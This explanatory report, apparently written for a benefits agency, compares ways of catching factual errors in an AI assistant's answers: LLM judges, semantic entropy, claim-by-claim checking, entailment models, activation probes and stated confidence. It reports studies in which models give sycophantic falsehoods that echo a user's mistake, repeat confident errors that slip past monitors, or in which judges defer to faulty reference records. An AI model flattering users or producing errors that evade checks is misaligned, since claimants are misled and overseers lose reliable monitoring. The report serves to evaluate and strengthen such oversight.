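Most benefits questions have an answer on one page, so showing the judge the source should help the agency more than it helped these researchers. But a claimant might ask how a pay rise affects three benefits at once, and the search might return the rules for only two. To find out how often this happens, staff can check a sample of questions to see whether the supplied pages are enough to answer them. The judge's verdict deserves little trust when the pages are not enough.

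### When the source is wrong

The judge can also confirm a false answer because the page it checks against is wrong. In a test by Kumar and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 44.6% of 500 factual questions correctly without any material, 94.8% with the right material, and 32.8% with a plausible falsehood in place of that material. A judge that checks groundedness against the same false text will approve most of the resulting errors.

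An answer may also be wrong because the search returned the page for a similar benefit, even if that page is up to date. The assistant may then quote the wrong rules accurately, and a judge shown only that page has no sign that a better one exists.

A second, independent search can help with this. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a grader that searches for evidence using only the question, so the answer cannot influence which evidence comes back. If the agency searched for "winter heating payment 31 March", it might well find last year's page, because that page contains the false date. A search for the deadline that leaves out the date is more likely to find the current page.

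The agency should keep this score separate from the groundedness score, because only the independent search can reveal a bad page or a bad first search. That search will also fail if the agency has never corrected its guidance.

### A record with gaps

An agency might try to deal with outdated pages by keeping a record of withdrawn guidance and adding the relevant entry to the judge's prompt. How well this works depends on how well the record is kept. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested what happens when an entry is missing.

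They used internet standards, which engineers publish as numbered documents called RFCs. The publisher's index records which document replaced which, and when. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote questions asking which document specified a topic on a given date. They paired them with four kinds of answer:

- an outdated citation, which names the old document after its replacement;
- a current citation, which names the new document on the same date;
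- a date control, which names the old document on a date before the new one existed and is therefore correct;
- a decoy, which names an older document that a newer one has updated but not replaced, and is also correct.

Date controls show whether the judge compares dates or just rejects old documents. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B flagged 42 of 48 outdated citations but also 43 of the 48 date controls, so it was rejecting nearly every old document regardless of the date. The four judges in the main test flagged almost no date controls.

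Shah and colleagues also scored each verdict by its stated reason. They counted an outdated citation as caught only if the judge said a newer document had replaced it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, it complained about 22 of the 48 current citations, but none of the complaints were about replacement. If Shah and colleagues had ignored the reasons, they would have counted all 22 as mistakes about dates.

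With a complete record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The judges still received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
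|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could recognise nearly all the outdated citations from the texts alone, but it passed 23 of the 24 when the record listed the documents as current. The other judges also caught fewer with the record than without it. Wording the record as "no replacement recorded", which was literally true, did not restore the lost catches. In most of the missed cases the judge passed the answer without comment, so a person reading its explanations would have found no warning.

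The judges may have had good reason to rely on a record that the prompt presented as authoritative. The record also prevented some mistakes. Gemini flagged 6 of the 48 decoys when it saw only the texts, and none when it also saw the record. The warning brought back the catches, but also those 6 false alarms.

The samples are small, and a second random choice of missing entries gave somewhat different numbers, with Gemini falling from 22 catches to 4. But all four judges lost catches both times and gained none. Replacement RFCs tend to resemble the documents they replace. Where the titles differed, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 7 of 15 outdated citations from the texts and Gemma caught 2, so an agency whose new pages don't resemble the old ones should expect lower figures.

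The results suggest that the gate would work better if a program looked up each cited page in the record and the judge checked the texts without seeing the record. The gate would flag an answer if either check found a problem. On these 48 outdated citations, the lookup alone would catch the 24 that remained in the damaged record, and Gemini would catch 23 of the other 24 from the texts, for a total of 47. Gemini caught 25 when it had the damaged record in its prompt. The new arrangement would also produce the 6 false alarms on decoys.

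### When a reference answer helps

A reference answer gives the judge something definite to compare with. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. In some settings, adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts. Human judgements on a subset generally agreed with the changes.

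*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar pattern in numerical ratings. Twelve judge models scored single responses without a reference, and their scores bunched near the top of the scale. A gate with a threshold of 80 would have trouble separating answers that all score around 90.

A judge without a reference answer can also be too strict, so an agency cannot assume it will be lenient. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 31% of the correct answers about solar cells when it had no reference answer. The wording of the task may matter, since asking a judge to list defects probably encourages complaints, while asking for a rating may encourage high marks.

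A reference answer helps most when a question has only one right answer. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on such factual questions and on news summaries. The table shows its balanced accuracy.

| What the judge saw besides the output | Factual questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
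| Source and reference | 0.903 | 0.618 |

On the factual questions, the reference helped the judge more than the source did. Part of this advantage is trivial, because a correct answer usually repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference (88%) than with the source (85%).

On the summaries, the judge did much worse when it was shown a correct, human-written reference summary along with the source article. The share of correct sentences that it flagged rose from 31% to 70%. A human-written summary leaves out most of an article, and the judge seems to have treated facts missing from the summary as unsupported, even when they were in the article. The result held in three runs but comes from one collection and one judge.

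*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) found the same limit with typed decision models. Given a reference answer, 11 of the 14 models it tested were right on more than 90% of JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. But on a test of precise instruction-following, a small model called Kev-4B was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% with a checklist. Many answers can satisfy the same instruction, so an answer that differs from the reference may still be correct.

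Some benefits questions, such as "What is the last day to claim?", have one answer, while others, such as "What help can I get with heating costs?", have many acceptable ones. For the second type, the agency can replace the model answer with a checklist of facts that an answer must include and facts that it must not contradict. This also reduces the risk of the judge penalising extra detail. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge made the opposite mistake as well, accepting vague answers that left out a necessary detail that a checklist could include, such as the name of the responsible ministry.

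References can also be incomplete or outdated. Feng and colleagues had people check answers against the facts without seeing the reference list. They estimated that about 30% of the answers originally marked wrong were factually correct. A match with the reference was much more reliable, since only about 4% of the answers marked correct were wrong.

The grader therefore accepts an answer that matches the reference unless it also contains a serious error. If the answer doesn't match, the grader checks it against the independently retrieved evidence. On new answers, it rejected far fewer correct ones than a judge with only the reference, giving them an average penalty of 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.198. But it gave wrong answers more credit, averaging 0.073 compared with 0.027. The reference-only judge may be the better choice for an agency that worries most about confident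 errors, even though it rejects more correct answers.

### When the judge and the reference disagree

A reference answer is useful only if the judge applies it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade against the replacements. A judge that followed its instructions should have accepted answers that matched the new reference and rejected those that matched the original.

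On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing, when the reference answer was replaced with a random one of the same type. It fell from 99.1% to 77.1% when the replacement was plausible. The judges relied on what they had learned in training, and the drop nearly disappeared when a changed reference matched the judge's own answer.

Newer judges can do much better. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets, and a reasoning version of Qwen 3 30B lost far fewer than the ordinary version. Changing the prompt helped less. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference cut its drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step raised the drop to 66.2.

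The benefits agency risks using a judge that learned an old rule. When the earnings limit for carer's support rises from £150 to £165, staff will update the reference, but the judge might still mark £165 as wrong. Lee and colleagues found that judges followed the reference more closely on facts that change quickly, which is somewhat reassuring. The risk may be greater when the government suddenly changes a long-standing rule.

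In other studies, judges followed wrong references. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested judges that check the values AI agents pass to software tools, such as a date or an account number. On two benchmarks, changing only the value named in the reference made judges accept correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave judges a deliberately false solution to use in marking students' work. The judges then gave some correct answers almost no marks because they differed from the false solution.

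Judges may defer more to the reference when they have no firm answer of their own, as with a value that belongs to one customer's case. That does not fully explain the physics results, since the same models marked the work well without any solution. The agency should therefore test its judge by taking 50 questions, changing each reference to a plausible wrong answer, and checking whether the verdicts change to match. If they don't, the judge may also ignore an updated rule, but if they do, it will also repeat any mistakes in the reference list.

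### Which texts to supply

For live answers with a source, the judge should receive the question, the answer and the relevant parts of the guidance, and cite a sentence for each complaint. The agency can test this by running its planted errors with and without the guidance. If the catch rate hardly changes, either the judge is not using the guidance or the search is supplying the wrong parts. The agency should also plant errors in the guidance itself. A judge that sees only the altered page should miss those errors, and an independent search or a program that checks dates should catch some of them.

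When staff have written reference answers, as they would for a release gate, the judge can use them for questions with one right answer. Each reference answer needs a date and a named person who reviews it when the rules change. For open questions, the judge needs a checklist, plus the source if the agency wants to catch unsupported additions.

Sometimes the agency has neither, for example when a claimant asks about a scheme that its guidance does not cover. A judge's approval is then weak evidence that the answer is true, and a panel of judges may add little. The safer choice is to have the assistant decline or pass the question to staff. If the agency wants to use the judge anyway, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala recommend first calibrating it on a sample that has reference answers. Staff could write reference answers for 200 past questions, then run the judge on the assistant's answers with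 and without those references. If the judge rejects 30 answers with the references that it passed without them, and staff confirm that 25 of those are wrong, the agency has found 25 wrong answers that its gate would have released.

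## Choosing a method that detects factual errors

An LLM judge that reads a whole answer at once is one kind of error detector. Most alternatives compare several answers to the same question, check each claim against evidence, use an entailment model to test whether a source supports a claim, or measure the answering model's confidence. They differ in what they need, how much they cost to run and which errors they miss, and several are weakest at catching errors that the answering model makes confidently.

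Studies usually report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. AUROC summarizes performance across all cut-offs, so it does not show what share of wrong answers the detector would catch at the cut-off the agency chooses.

### Comparing repeated answers

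SelfCheckGPT, published in 2023, and semantic entropy both assume that a model's answers stay consistent when it has learned a fact and vary when it is guessing. The agency only needs to ask its model the same question several times, so both methods work with a closed model, which customers can use but not inspect.

SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of the answer meant for the claimant with several further answers. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) used the version it described as the strongest, in which an entailment model estimates how likely a further answer is to contradict the original.

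Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. With ten samples, it works like this:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, at a setting that lets its answers vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think" count as one answer.
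3. Divide the size of each group by ten to get its share, p(c).
4. Compute H = −Σ p(c) log p(c) over the groups.

Suppose a claimant asks for the last day to claim the winter heating payment, which is 31 January. Five samples give 31 January, three give 31 March and two give 28 February. With natural logarithms,

H = −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) = 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03.

The entropy H would reach its maximum, log 10 = 2.30, if all ten answers were different. *HalluScan* (2026) divides H by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, here 0.45. A gate with a cut-off below 0.45 would flag the answer.

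It would do so whichever date the claimant was about to receive, because H measures the spread of answers to a question, not any one answer. SelfCheckGPT does distinguish between the two dates. "31 January" conflicts with five of the ten samples and "31 March", the false date, conflicts with seven, so "31 March" gets the higher risk score.

Now suppose all ten samples give 31 March. They form one group with a share of 1, and since log 1 = 0, H = 0. SelfCheckGPT finds no contradictions either. Both methods give this false answer the best possible score, the same score they would give if all ten were correct, and the gate releases it.

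Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, rather than errors a model repeats consistently. They described arbitrary errors as a subset of hallucinations, the usual name for made-up content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a later paper, is less careful. It recommends semantic entropy as a "safety gate" and describes answers with low entropy as more trustworthy. That may be true on average, but a doctor who reads a low score as a sign of safety will be misled when the model repeats the same error consistently.

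A high score is also hard to interpret. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that it indicates uncertainty but not the cause. The model may lack the fact, or the claimant's question may apply to two benefits.

The method takes a lot of computation. With ten extra samples per question, the benefits assistant would write 100,000 extra answers a day. Grouping ten answers takes up to 90 entailment checks, because the model has to test each of the 45 pairs in both directions.

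Recent tests make it hard to justify generating extra answers to detect factual errors. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mainly with four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On retrieval-augmented answers, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61, depending on the model, and the entailment version of SelfCheckGPT had 0.61 to 0.71. Perplexity did slightly better, at 0.62 to 0.74, and needs only the probabilities the model assigned to the words of a single answer. The tests used five samples per question, and more might have helped semantic entropy.

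*BEACON* (2026) reports similarly weak results for the two methods when used alone, 0.595 for semantic entropy and 0.579 for an approximation of SelfCheckGPT. Combining semantic entropy with 30 other signals raised the best result to 0.825. Disagreement between samples is therefore useful evidence for a gate, but a poor basis for one on its own.

Long answers cause a further problem, because a model that has written one false claim tends to build on it. If the assistant wrongly tells a claimant that she qualifies for a benefit, it may go on to describe the amount, the form and the deadline without hesitation. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers against the web and compared the first error in each run of false claims with those directly after it. In four Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the follow-on errors were nearly four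 times as common as the first errors (10,900 against 2,858), but their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

FActScore, from 2023, introduced the idea of splitting a text into small claims and checking each, so that one false claim cannot hide in a long answer. Suppose the assistant writes: "If you are over 66, you can claim the winter heating payment until 31 January. It is worth £200." The checker would

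1. split the text into claims about the deadline and the amount;
2. rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "it" with the name of the payment and keeping the condition about age;
3. search for evidence on each claim;
4. have a model decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does not settle it;
5. combine the verdicts into one for the whole answer.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. If the checker drops "if you are over 66", it will test a claim the assistant never made. *ElementCheck* (2026) criticises claim-based methods for this instability and their cost, and checks the factual elements within each sentence instead of splitting everything into claims. An answer with five claims could need one model call for the split, five searches and five verdicts, though a team can save money by putting several verdicts in one call.

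False alarms also become more likely as the number of claims in an answer grows. If the checker wrongly rejects 3% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one claim in 26% of answers with ten claims that are all true.

Retrieved evidence can greatly improve the grading of answers that a reference list does not cover. In a study of short-answer grading, Feng and colleagues tested judges on 26 answers that did not match the references but that annotators judged factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges also given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. On fresh questions, the full grader reached an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.930 for the best judge given only the references. The 0.985 is optimistic for live use, because the grader also had reference answers and relied on them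 first.

A fact-checking system can fail in its search for evidence or in its verdict, and the two failures need different fixes. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) traced each of one system's mistakes to its origin. When the evidence was easy to find, one search found all of it for 226 of 228 claims, and more complex searches did not improve the results. Of the 62 errors on claims that had evidence, 56 occurred when the model had all the evidence, so a better search could not have prevented them.

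The pattern was reversed with a harder collection of evidence. In 37 errors, the collection did not contain the evidence needed, and in 28 it did but the search did not return it. Only 20 errors occurred after the search had found every cited page. The agency should therefore read a sample of its checker's mistakes before spending money on a better search or model.

Claim-by-claim checking also misses omissions, because it tests only what the answer contains. For example, if the assistant leaves out that a claimant must report a pay rise, every claim it does make may still be true. A checklist of required facts can catch such omissions for common questions.

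### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. It can judge each claim in a claim-by-claim check, or compare an answer's sentences directly with the page that the assistant used. Such models are usually much smaller than an LLM judge and return a probability instead of writing text, so one check is fast and takes little compute. Each claim still needs at least one check, and more if the source is too long for the model to read at once.

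These models suit the retrieval-augmented benefits assistant well because its software already has the source pages. Kumar and colleagues found that an entailment-based checker did about as well as an LLM judge on such answers, although the checker wrongly flagged many paraphrases.

The choice of source text matters as much as the choice of model. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) tested an 11-billion-parameter entailment model on 900 chatbot answers that people had labelled as right or wrong. The source was a short reference answer, and the claim was the chatbot's longer answer. The model flagged 395 of the 401 wrong answers, but also 468 of the 499 right ones. A reference such as "31 January" cannot support a sentence that also names the payment and explains how to claim it, so the model treated almost every full sentence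 as unsupported. Even with the best cut-off for each set of answers, its agreement with people was modest (kappa of at most 0.40).

The agency also has to decide how to treat claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Flagging only contradictions would miss an invented amount when the source gives none, but flagging every unsupported claim would also catch harmless remarks such as "You may want to keep a copy of your form". The agency could require support for amounts, dates and eligibility rules, and flag other sentences only if the source contradicts them.

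An entailment model, like any groundedness check, will pass a false answer that matches an outdated page. It may also fail when a claim depends on two pages, such as one that defines a partner and another that sets the income limit for couples, because neither page alone supports the claim.

### Probes that read internal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones using these activations. To train one, a team collects answers from its model, labels them as right or wrong, records the activations and fits the classifier. Once deployed, the probe scores an answer from activations the model has already computed, which adds almost no computation and can happen while the model is still writing.

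To use a probe, the team needs labelled answers and access to the model's activations, which usually means an open model. Probes are often the strongest of the methods that use no outside evidence. In tests by Li and colleagues on retrieval-augmented answers, SAPLMA, a simple probe from 2023, had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.78 and beat semantic entropy with every model. Not every method that uses activations does as well. CCS, which looks for a direction in the activations that separates true from false, had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57 on the same task.

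Probes also work better than uncertainty scores on long answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to flag invented names and other entities as they appeared. Simple probes reached an AUROC above 0.85, and probes trained together with a small set of extra model weights exceeded 0.89. A measure of the model's uncertainty about each word reached at most 0.74. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the better probes found about two-thirds of the invented entities, which would help the agency but still miss about a third.

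*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024 to avoid the compute needed for repeated sampling. These probes learn to predict semantic entropy from one answer. They presumably miss the same errors that semantic entropy misses, because the entropy is zero when a model repeats an error every time, and a perfect probe would predict zero too.

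The main weakness of probes is that they may learn a feature of the training examples instead of truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements without the word "not". At some early layers, the probes classified similar statements almost perfectly but got nearly every negated statement wrong. Probes that read middle layers did much better.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes for Llama 3.3 70B that scored above 0.95 on the kind of falsehood they were trained on. Many also transferred well to other kinds, but the probes failed to detect sycophantic falsehoods, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken view. This failure is more worrying for an advice service, because a claimant who mentions a wrong deadline in a question might prompt such an error. The agency should include questions with mistaken assumptions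 in both the training data and the test.

Error detection may also have a limit that no training data can raise. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones is often missing even from a model's internal states. This is plausible for outdated guidance, since a model that has seen only the old earnings limit has no internal sign that the figure is wrong.

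### Asking the model how sure it is

The detection method that takes the fewest resources is to ask the model to include a confidence score from 0 to 100 with its answer. This adds only a few words and requires no extra samples, sources or access to activations. How well it works depends heavily on the model.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared stated confidence with accuracy in current models. On the easier version of the test, the confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 roughly matched its accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave an average confidence of about 98 but was right about 82% of the time. On the harder version, in which the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of 90 or more for 118 answers and a lower one for five. A gate that blocked everything below 90 would have stopped one right answer and four of the 26 wrong ones, a catch rate of 15%.

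*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that some newer models were less well calibrated than older ones, although larger models and more reasoning generally helped. It tested leading models on multiple-choice questions and scored them by the squared gap between their stated confidence and the result, so lower is better. Two models beat the human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.103 and tended to understate its confidence, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst with 0.367.

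Good calibration is not enough for a gate. A model that reports 92% confidence in every answer and is right 92% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence scores cannot distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The agency should use AUROC to check whether confidence is lower on wrong answers.

A variant called P(True) asks the model whether its own answer is true and reads the probability it assigns to the word "True". Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten open models in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*. Across three sets of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 27 to 37 percentage points. For the same answers, changing only the language of the true-or-false question moved the gap by up to 4 points. An agency that serves claimants in several languages would have to test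 the method in each one.

Letting a model decline to answer can reveal more errors than asking it for a confidence score. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two open models factual questions in many different wordings. In 36% of the cases where the model's original answer was wrong, no rewording or change of settings produced either a right answer or an expression of doubt. When one of the instructions allowed the model to reply "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share in which the model expressed doubt rose from 2% to 32%.

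The agency should still count the correct answers it loses. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a prompt that encouraged hedging. With Qwen3-8B, the prompt removed about 75% of the confident errors they tested, but also about 35% of the correct answers. With Mistral-7B, it removed only 8% of the errors and 3% of the correct answers.

### How faulty labels flattered detectors

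To evaluate a detector, researchers need to know which test answers are wrong. Labelling thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so many studies compared each answer with a short reference and counted it as wrong if the two shared too few words. Suppose the reference is "31 January" and the assistant writes, "You can claim the winter heating payment until the end of January." The answer is right, but this rule would label it an error because it shares only one word with the reference.

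Overlap scoring is especially likely to mislabel longer answers as incorrect, because the extra words lower the score. A detector that only responds to length can then appear to detect errors.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) evaluated the same detectors twice, once with labels based on word overlap and once with labels from an LLM judge that agreed better with people. The largest drop with the judge's labels was for perplexity with Mistral 7B on one set of questions, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Semantic entropy fell less on the same questions, from 0.836 to 0.729, and a few other results improved. Simple rules based on answer length matched or beat some of the sophisticated methods.

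According to human labels, only 40% of the answers that word overlap marked wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% of those the LLM judge marked wrong. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both percentages are probably lower than they would be for ordinary answers.

Replacing word overlap with an LLM judge does not solve the problem if the judge's instructions define an error incorrectly. Valjakka and colleagues prompted judges in two ways: to mark an answer wrong if it contained anything the short reference did not support, or to do so only if a claim contradicted the reference or was false. The table compares the resulting labels with a human annotator's.

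| Source of the labels | Wrong answers marked wrong | Right answers marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, with a tuned cut-off | 51% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4, told to look for unsupported claims | 99% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4, told to look for false claims | 88% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to look for unsupported claims | 89% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to look for false claims | 86% | 11% |

With the wrong prompt, GPT-5.4 marked three-quarters of the right answers as wrong, usually because those answers included extra true details. Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have interpreted the same prompt more leniently. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the models' general ability, so it's worth checking any labelling judge against a few hundred human labels.

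Yeom and colleagues compared their judge's labels with those of human reviewers on a sample of multiple-choice answers. The judge marked 66% of the answers as correct, whereas the reviewers accepted only 38%. Relying on the judge's labels would have understated the gap in accuracy between English and Hindi questions as 3.8 percentage points instead of 19.8.

Bad labels can also lead a team to choose the wrong gate. Feng and colleagues labeled answers as correct if they exactly matched a reference, then used those labels to choose between ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence. The chosen adjustments were much better than the raw confidence by those labels, but worse by human labels on the same answers. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, for every 100 answers, they accepted 57 fewer correct ones and rejected only 8 more wrong ones. On new questions, the disadvantage was much smaller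 and could have been due to chance.

How a study treats refusals also matters. *The Illusion of Progress* counted them as hallucinations, while Li and colleagues left them out. Counting them makes detection look easier because answers such as "I'm not sure" are easy to spot, even though they mislead nobody. Kim and colleagues found that uncertainty-based detectors gave such answers higher average risk scores than any other kind, including confident errors.

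Few published AUROC figures are therefore safe to compare across studies. Even the results of Li and colleagues, who tested all 16 detectors the same way, depend on labels from GPT-4o-mini, a small model. To choose between two detectors, the agency should run both on its own answers, with refusals removed and labels from benefits experts. It should also include answer length as a third "detector", because a method that does no better than length is not worth paying for.

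### Why repeated errors are the hard case

Taking more samples does not help detect errors that a model makes consistently. Suppose a model gives the false deadline of 31 March 99% of the time. Ten samples will all agree in about nine cases out of ten. A hundred samples will probably include one that differs, which gives H ≈ 0.06. A true deadline that the model gives 99% of the time has the same H, so extra samples cannot distinguish the two cases. They only measure more precisely how strongly the model favours an answer.

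Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested detectors on self-consistent errors. They sampled 15 more answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original answer. The table gives the range of AUROC across four open models and two question sets.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Errors repeated in every sample |
|---|---|---|
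| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on the repeated errors because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the samples agreed. Its score can fall below 0.5 because some correct answers vary a little and so look riskier than errors that never vary. The other detectors also did worse, which is more informative because they do not compare samples. The probes in this comparison were trained and run on the same set of questions. When they were trained on one set and run on the other, their scores on repeated errors fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

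How common such errors are depends on which wrong answers are counted. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of one small model's wrong answers were identical in ten samples. Huang and colleagues counted only wrong answers to which the model had assigned an average probability of at least 0.95 per word, and 68.4% of those were identical in ten samples. The higher figure is more relevant to the agency, because these are the errors that a confidence threshold lets through.

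Huang and colleagues also found that the training which turns a language model into a chat assistant makes these errors much more common. They put 22,267 factual questions to five open models before and after this training. The number of errors each model made with a probability of 0.95 or more rose from between 38 and 104 to between 560 and 2,061. Among these high-probability answers, agreement between samples barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.52 for another. Discarding the least certain fifth of these answers raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7% for the first model and from 73.8% to 79.3% for the second.

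Better models may not solve the problem. When Tan and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied but about as many that repeated, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the total. The models in these studies had at most 72 billion parameters and are much weaker than today's leading systems, so the exact shares will differ. But the overconfidence of GPT-5.6-sol suggests that confident errors persist.

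Detecting errors that a model makes consistently requires information from outside that model, and a second model can provide some. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got wrong the same way every time. This is why a second probe helped in the table above. Tan and colleagues feed the first model's answer to another model and read that model's activations, so an agency can use the method even if its own assistant runs on a closed model. In one test on repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B alone scored 0.874, compared with 0.825 for a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself.

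The low overlap is compatible with the earlier finding that judge models share many mistakes, because two models can invent different wrong answers to a question and still both accept a plausible wrong answer when shown one. Asking the second model to answer the question independently may therefore work better than asking it to approve the first model's reply.

Documents provide more than a second model can when a fact is recent or local. Kim and colleagues compared methods that try to correct errors, and only those that brought in external knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the errors that survive every rewording. That share was still only about 20%, probably because the added material often did not contain the missing fact. (Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors "confabulations". Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for errors that vary, so a vendor who promises to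 detect confabulations should explain which kind.)

Retrieval may make the benefits assistant more likely to repeat errors. If the software supplies the same outdated page every time, all ten samples will give the old earnings limit, and their agreement will reflect the page rather than the model's knowledge. An independent search or a current list of limits can reveal the change.

### Matching the method to the situation

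The agency can combine methods, for example by running a cheap one on every answer and checking each claim in answers that contain an amount, a date or an eligibility rule. It should choose those answers by content rather than low confidence, because a confidence filter would let confident errors through to claimants.

| Situation | Suitable method | Cost per answer | Errors it still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
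| The search reliably supplies the right, current page | Entailment model that compares each claim with the page | One or more fast checks per claim | Claims that depend on several pages; omissions |
| Pages may be outdated, or the search may pick the wrong one | Claim-by-claim check with a separate search based on the question | A call to split the answer, plus a search and a verdict per claim | Facts missing from the collection; omissions |
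| The model is open and staff have labelled many answers | Probe, preferably with a second model's probe | Almost nothing for the first; one reading of the answer for the second | New topics; agreement with a claimant's mistake; outdated pages |
| The model is closed and no source exists | Independent answer from a different model, or a probe on an open model that reads the answer | One extra answer or one reading | Errors that both models learned |
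| The aim is only to find questions on which the model is guessing | SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy | Five to ten extra answers, plus comparisons | Every error that the model repeats |
| The budget allows only a rough first filter | Stated confidence or word probabilities, after a test on the agency's own answers | A few extra words at most | Most confident errors |

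## Setting the threshold and working out what gets through

Any detector the agency chooses will miss some wrong answers and flag some right ones, and the threshold determines the rate of each. The agency can use those two rates and the assistant's own error rate to work out how often claimants will receive a wrong answer.

### From two rates to an error rate

The benefits assistant gives 800 wrong and 9,200 right answers a day. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the gate blocks 920 of the right answers and releases 8,280. The table shows the result for three catch rates.

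| Catch rate | Wrong answers released | All answers released | Share of released answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 480 | 8,760 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 720 | 9,000 | 8.0% |
| 5% | 760 | 9,040 | 8.4% |

If the gate catches 10% of wrong answers, it blocks 1,000 answers a day without changing the error rate. If it catches only 5%, a wrong answer is more likely to pass than a right one, so claimants would be better off without it.

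To get the general rule, let *c* be the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The gate releases a share 1 − *c* of the wrong answers and 1 − *f* of the right ones, so

(wrong ÷ right) after the gate = (wrong ÷ right) before the gate × (1 − c) / (1 − f).

The last factor is below 1 only when *c* is greater than *f*. A gate therefore lowers the error rate only if its catch rate exceeds its false alarm rate, however good or bad the assistant is.

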